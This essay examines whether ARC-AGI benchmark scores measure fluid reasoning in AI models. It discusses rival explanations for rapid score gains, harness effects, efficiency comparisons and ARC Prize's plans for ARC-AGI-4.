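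ARC Prize claims more broadly that its benchmarks have predictive value. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time that pinpointed the arrival of fluid reasoning in leading AI systems, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 appeared. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 later coincided with the rise of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The foundation describes signalling these advances as the two benchmarks' "capstone achievement".

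The timing supports the claim about ARC-AGI-1. Scores stayed low for years while language models grew much larger, then jumped with o3. The claim about coding agents is weaker, because it describes two things that improved in the same year, when much else in AI improved too. Both may have improved because a program can check the answers, either by running a model's code against tests or by comparing its grid with the correct one. This makes both kinds of task well suited to training reasoning models. If that is why they improved, ARC-AGI-2 would be a good indicator of progress on tasks with checkable answers, but a less certain one for other tasks.

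*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that scores mean something different in models, arguing that a model's reasoning depends on knowledge of the domain, whereas human reasoning does not. The paper overstates the contrast, since people also find Raven's problems easier when the figures are familiar letters. But if models depend on domain knowledge much more than people do, a high ARC score is weaker evidence of how a model will reason in other domains than of how a person will.

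Even similar tests can give different results. Claude Opus 5 set a record on ARC-AGI-3 but only tied with two other models on the Witness games.

Researchers could test what ARC measures in people by giving the same group ARC puzzles and an established reasoning test such as Raven's. A strong correlation would support the view that ARC measures fluid reasoning, while a weak one would suggest that it measures a narrower skill, such as working with grids. Neither result would settle what the puzzles measure in models.

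### Scoring models on the categories of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It aims to test models on the whole range of human mental abilities, using ten abilities adapted from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

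Fluid reasoning appears as "on-the-spot reasoning", where GPT-4 scored nothing and GPT-5 got 7 of the 10 points.

| Part | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | 2 |
| Understanding what others believe | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 1 |
| Adapting to a changed rule | 1 | 0 |

The induction score comes from two private sets of Raven's matrices, each with a text version and a picture version. For each format, a model earns one point if its average percentile is at or above the human median and two points if that average reaches the 90th percentile.

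Hendrycks and colleagues point out that fluid reasoning tests strongly predict people's other abilities but may not do so for AI. To avoid inferring a model's general intelligence from one reasoning test, they test the other abilities separately and give fluid reasoning the same weight as each of them. Their method still assumes that Raven's measures induction in a model, which Aguilera Briones considers an open question that evidence from people can't answer.

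The test of adaptation, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, shows how much a score can depend on the details of the test. GPT-5 earned no credit on it here but comfortably beat the human standard in NeuroCognition. The two studies used different versions and passing marks, so they may not contradict each other, but read separately they suggest opposite conclusions about GPT-5's flexibility.

Another objection is that the total score is an ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Scores of 90 and 10 average 50, the same as two scores of 50. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalise imbalance, such as the geometric mean, which is 30 for scores of 90 and 10. GPT-5 drops to about 24% on the proposed measure, according to *Coherence based measure of AGI*, an online post about the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point. They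 warn that a system could score 90% overall while being unable to store new memories, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

A forum post, *A bad definition of AGI*, objects that GPT-5 lacks something most people have, though nobody has defined it precisely. The post describes a model that made a requested change and then, when asked, said the change was a bad idea. This is hard to turn into a test, but the objection is worth taking seriously because psychologists design intelligence tests to rank people, so the tests tend to leave out abilities that nearly everyone has. Hendrycks and colleagues tested one such ability, remembering conversations from earlier days, and both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. A list of abilities drawn from human tests could easily miss others.

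## Did low scores show a deficit in fluid intelligence, and have high scores ended it?

The best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. Either models' fluid reasoning improved greatly in those eight months, or the scores also measured something else. Researchers and companies have offered five main explanations, and more than one could be partly right.

### Base models retrieve, reasoning models adapt

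François Chollet and ARC Prize believe that the deficit was real and that reasoning models began to remove it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't solve it by recalling an answer.
2. Base language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024, yet GPT-4o still solved only 5% of ARC-AGI-1 when it answered directly.
3. Scores jumped once models could adapt to the puzzle in front of them by testing ideas before they answered.

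*ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) and *ARC-AGI-3* (April 2026) conclude that base models lacked fluid reasoning and that reasoning models have some. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that base models can only memorise patterns and interpolate between them, and it reports that even the newest ones still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* is more cautious about reasoning models, crediting them with "non-zero fluid intelligence".

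Failing a puzzle doesn't show a complete lack of fluid intelligence. GPT-4o also wrote the programs in Ryan Greenblatt's search, which solved 42% of the public puzzles. Those puzzles had been online for years, so some recall is possible, but a model that could only retrieve would probably not have written working programs for so many different rules. GPT-4o could evidently propose correct rules some of the time, but it had no way to check them when it had to answer at once. ARC Prize's conclusion therefore holds for the systems it tested, but the claim that base models only retrieve is too strong.

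GPT-6 Astra's results make the distinction between the two kinds of model less clear. ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none". Astra saw the result of every move and could write notes as it played, so it could adapt during a game without thinking at length before each move. This fits the third premise if "adapting" includes learning from one's own moves, but it fits poorly with the idea that fluid reasoning requires long chains of hidden reasoning.

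### Knowledge and a way to check

In early 2026, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models do well only where their training covers the subject well and they can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a subject in this way, so a deficit remains. As evidence, *ARC Prize 2025* cited AI results at two contests that meet both conditions, a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score at the ICPC programming contest.

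The events of July seemed to support this. OpenAI wrote on 29 July that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, yet Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, also from July, called that score "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and code. This combination of abilities would be very strange in a person, but ARC Prize's account predicts it, because mathematics, unlike an unfamiliar game, has a huge literature.

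Astra scored 99.9% in September. This result is little evidence about whether a system needs a way to check its predictions, because the games had always provided one. A player who predicts that a key will move a block to the left finds out at once whether the prediction was right, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

The knowledge condition is harder to defend, because the designers tried to avoid any similarity to existing games and the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones. ARC Prize could answer that developers supplied the missing knowledge by training on invented games that resemble the test's, a risk that *ARC-AGI-3* had pointed out in April. Outsiders can't check this for the best models. If every success counts as a sign of hidden training, the knowledge condition no longer predicts anything.

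Smaller models fit ARC Prize's account better. These are some of the ARC Prize results from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview (Inception) | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 61.3% | 2.82% |

All four do at least as well as the average person on the static puzzles but can hardly play the games. Limited memory may explain some of the difference, since the games are much longer than the puzzles. Still, if their ARC-AGI-2 scores reflected a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, we would expect them to do better on the games.

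Faisal reports that when ARC Prize released its competition results on 4 December 2026, it discussed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid flows when an outside force acts on it. ARC Prize said that AI could now work exhaustively through open problems once someone had formalised them. It added that this requires finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

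The proofs refute the view that models can only repeat known results, but not ARC Prize's claim, because mathematics meets both conditions. They also expose a weakness in the contrast with people, who need years of study themselves before they can prove theorems about prime numbers. If people have an advantage, it is more likely to be in work that can't be reliably checked, such as deciding which question is worth asking. ARC scores can't measure that advantage, because every puzzle and game has a definite solution.

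### Were the test conditions to blame?

The Decoder reported that, in the spring of 2026, ARC Prize traced the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to three systematic reasoning errors. OpenAI staff later watched Sol play and agreed that it "didn't appear too bright", but they explained its score differently. They argued that a score measures a model together with its settings, and that better memory alone had raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

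Poor memory seems to explain a minority of Sol's shortfall from a perfect score and nearly all of Astra's. Sol was 86.7 points short before the change, and better memory recovered 25 of those points, or 29%. Astra was 37.3 points short in the Standard harness in September, and the adapter recovered all but 0.1 points. These shares are only approximate because the two models played different sets of games and the scoring formula isn't linear.

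Even with its memory restored, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. The model itself must have improved a great deal between July and September. Constantin's claim on 6 September that Astra's score came from the harness and not the model was at most half right.

Zeng and colleagues support OpenAI's side more strongly. With their Schema harness, Sol reached 95% on the public games with its weights unchanged, so it already had much of the necessary ability. But Schema gives the model a method of investigation, and ARC Prize wanted to know whether models would find one by themselves. Similarly, a pupil who solves a problem after a teacher suggests listing all the cases has reasoned well, but had help with the part many pupils find hardest.

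A technique that starts as outside help can also become part of a model's own ability. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that outside researchers first used step-by-step prompting with GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built the technique into o1. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too. Once a model uses such a method unprompted, in games and elsewhere, there is little reason to call it outside help.

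OpenAI also said that Sol had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's training data ended. This is some evidence that Sol could cope with new games in better conditions, but the game is a sequel, and players have written a lot about the original.

None of this explains the early failures on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where there is no history to lose.

### Search and preparation

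In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pfister and Jud argued that o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 was not a sign of general intelligence, which they define as achieving diverse goals in diverse worlds efficiently and with little knowledge. They wrote that ARC puzzles belong to a special class of problems that a system can solve by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, and that o3 did this with enormous computing power. Most problems in the world, they argued, come with no ready-made list of operations and no chance to test solutions in advance. They concluded that o3's method can't lead to general intelligence.

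The premise that o3 scored well through sheer numbers of attempts was open to doubt from the start. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, and o3 scored 75.7% with only six samples per puzzle, though each sample could contain a search of its own. Later models added to the doubt. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of a high ARC-AGI-1 score fell 390-fold in a year, from $4,500 a puzzle for o3 to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5%. They attribute most of the saving to running fewer attempts in parallel. If o3's score had depended on the number of attempts, a model that made far fewer should have done worse, unless training had made the search unnecessary.

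ARC-AGI-3 provides a better test, because every action a player tries is counted. If a level offers five possible actions and takes 20 moves to finish, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of that length. A player who tried them blindly would use far more actions than any person, whereas Astra used about half as many as the median successful player. ARC Prize notes that brute-force programs still need far more actions than people.

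Astra can also search for solutions without making moves in the game. In tests where it could run code, it wrote a pathfinder for a maze game called tu93, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. Even in the official tests, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, a commercial model might use tools that ARC Prize can't see.

But searching in a simulation helps only if the simulation is right, and Astra had to work out the rules from a limited number of observations before it could write one. Working out the rules is the part of the task that calls for fluid reasoning. People also look ahead through a maze before they move. The action counts therefore refute Pfister and Jud's argument about search, at least for the best models.

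The argument about preparation holds up better, because action counts don't measure what a model practised beforehand. Pfister and Jud's point about the wider world also holds up better. ARC Prize itself wrote in September that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and don't represent the open-endedness of reality.

In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues asked whether the field was closing the reasoning gap or "merely masking it with scale". They noted that systems within the competition's computing limits had scored only 16% to 24% on ARC-AGI-2, while unrestricted models scored around 85%. By December, the winning competition entry had scored 91% within the same limits. By their own test, scale at the time of solving no longer masks a gap on these puzzles, though scale in training still might.

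### Who is more efficient?

Chollet considers a system less intelligent than people if it matches their scores but needs far more resources. *ARC-AGI-3* lists several resources that could count, including data, time, computing and risk, but makes the "opinionated decision" to represent them all by the number of actions. By late 2026, different measures led to different conclusions about efficiency.

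| Resource | Who needs less | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new game | The best models | Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels |
| Money per static puzzle | Offline systems | They cost well under a dollar a puzzle, while ARC Prize paid testers $5 for each one solved, plus a fee |
| Money per game | Usually people | Astra cost about ten times as much per completed game |
| Energy | People | A brain runs on about 20 watts |
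| Practice on similar problems | People | Testers had a short tutorial or none, while some systems trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles |

A tester's brain, running at 20 watts, uses 30 watt-hours in a 90-minute session. One high-end graphics processor draws several hundred watts and uses that much energy in a few minutes.

Money and energy matter for deciding whether to use a model, but they are poor evidence about whether it can reason. Psychologists don't lower a person's Raven's score for using more energy during the test. Costs also change quickly. Vahdati and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort, but the offline systems of December already cost less than human effort on static puzzles.

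Practice matters more, because it affects whether a puzzle is new to the solver. The models have clearly had more practice than people on ARC-type puzzles. A defender of the models can reply that people have prepared in other ways, through years of handling objects and a long evolution before that, while a network starts from random numbers. Nobody knows how to measure these kinds of preparation on the same scale.

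Some systems need much less training. CompressARC solves a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without training on any other puzzle, and Case and Danger's AlexNot solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. But no system has yet achieved a high score with so little training and at such low cost.

### Replacing each beaten test

ARC Prize describes its aim as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence, and *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap "definitionally a moving target". When models close one gap, the foundation designs a test for another. Critics could object that no result would count against the foundation's position, because it can attribute failure to a lack of fluid intelligence and success to a test that was too narrow.

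The main defence is that Chollet set a condition for stopping in December 2024. He wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise a task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. People can test this by trying to devise one, and on this view each new benchmark is another attempt. If the attempts kept failing, that would refute Chollet's claim that general intelligence hasn't arrived.

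ARC Prize has also admitted when models did better than it expected. It has dropped its view that AI has no fluid intelligence. It had predicted that models would still need more actions than people, but in September it reported that Astra needed fewer. It wrote that Astra "clears this bar", although the official definition of beating ARC-AGI-3 covers all the private games and commercial models have official scores on only half of them.

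It is less clear what the foundation promised beforehand. In September it said it had made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of general intelligence. But Semafor's launch article, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, reported that the foundation itself claimed the test would do this. Chollet made a weaker claim in the same article, that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence. ARC Prize stood by that claim in September, when it called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization".

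Chollet's condition also has problems. Designers may fail to think of a suitable task even though one exists. They may also find a task, such as counting overlapping objects in a photograph, whose difficulty for AI has nothing to do with reasoning. The condition is therefore a reasonable test of whether AI can do everything people can, but a poor test of fluid reasoning.

The first official score above 80% came about five years after release for ARC-AGI-1, 11 months for ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months for ARC-AGI-3. The interval shrank partly because models improved. Developers also had more reason to prepare for the tests, because four leading AI companies had begun to publish their ARC scores by 2025.

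### ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the foundation calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. The foundation had this gap in mind before Astra's success. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction.

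The plan fits poorly with Chollet's condition, which concerns tasks that ordinary people find easy. Most people rarely invent anything important. In September, ARC Prize also said it was considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, and hardly anyone could do that. If ordinary people can't pass ARC-AGI-4, a model's low score won't show that it lacks an ability most people have.

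The test could still help settle the dispute about knowledge and checking. There is seldom an exact way to check whether an invention is right, so a good score on tasks that lack such a check would be hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's account of early 2026.

Scores from the first days after a test's release will probably be the most informative, because developers won't yet have trained on the format. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, above the human average, but scored only 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. Poor memory in the harness makes the drop hard to interpret. If ARC Prize tests models on ARC-AGI-4 with their memory intact from the first day, and publishes ordinary people's scores alongside theirs, it will be harder to attribute low scores to the harness or high scores to practice on the format.
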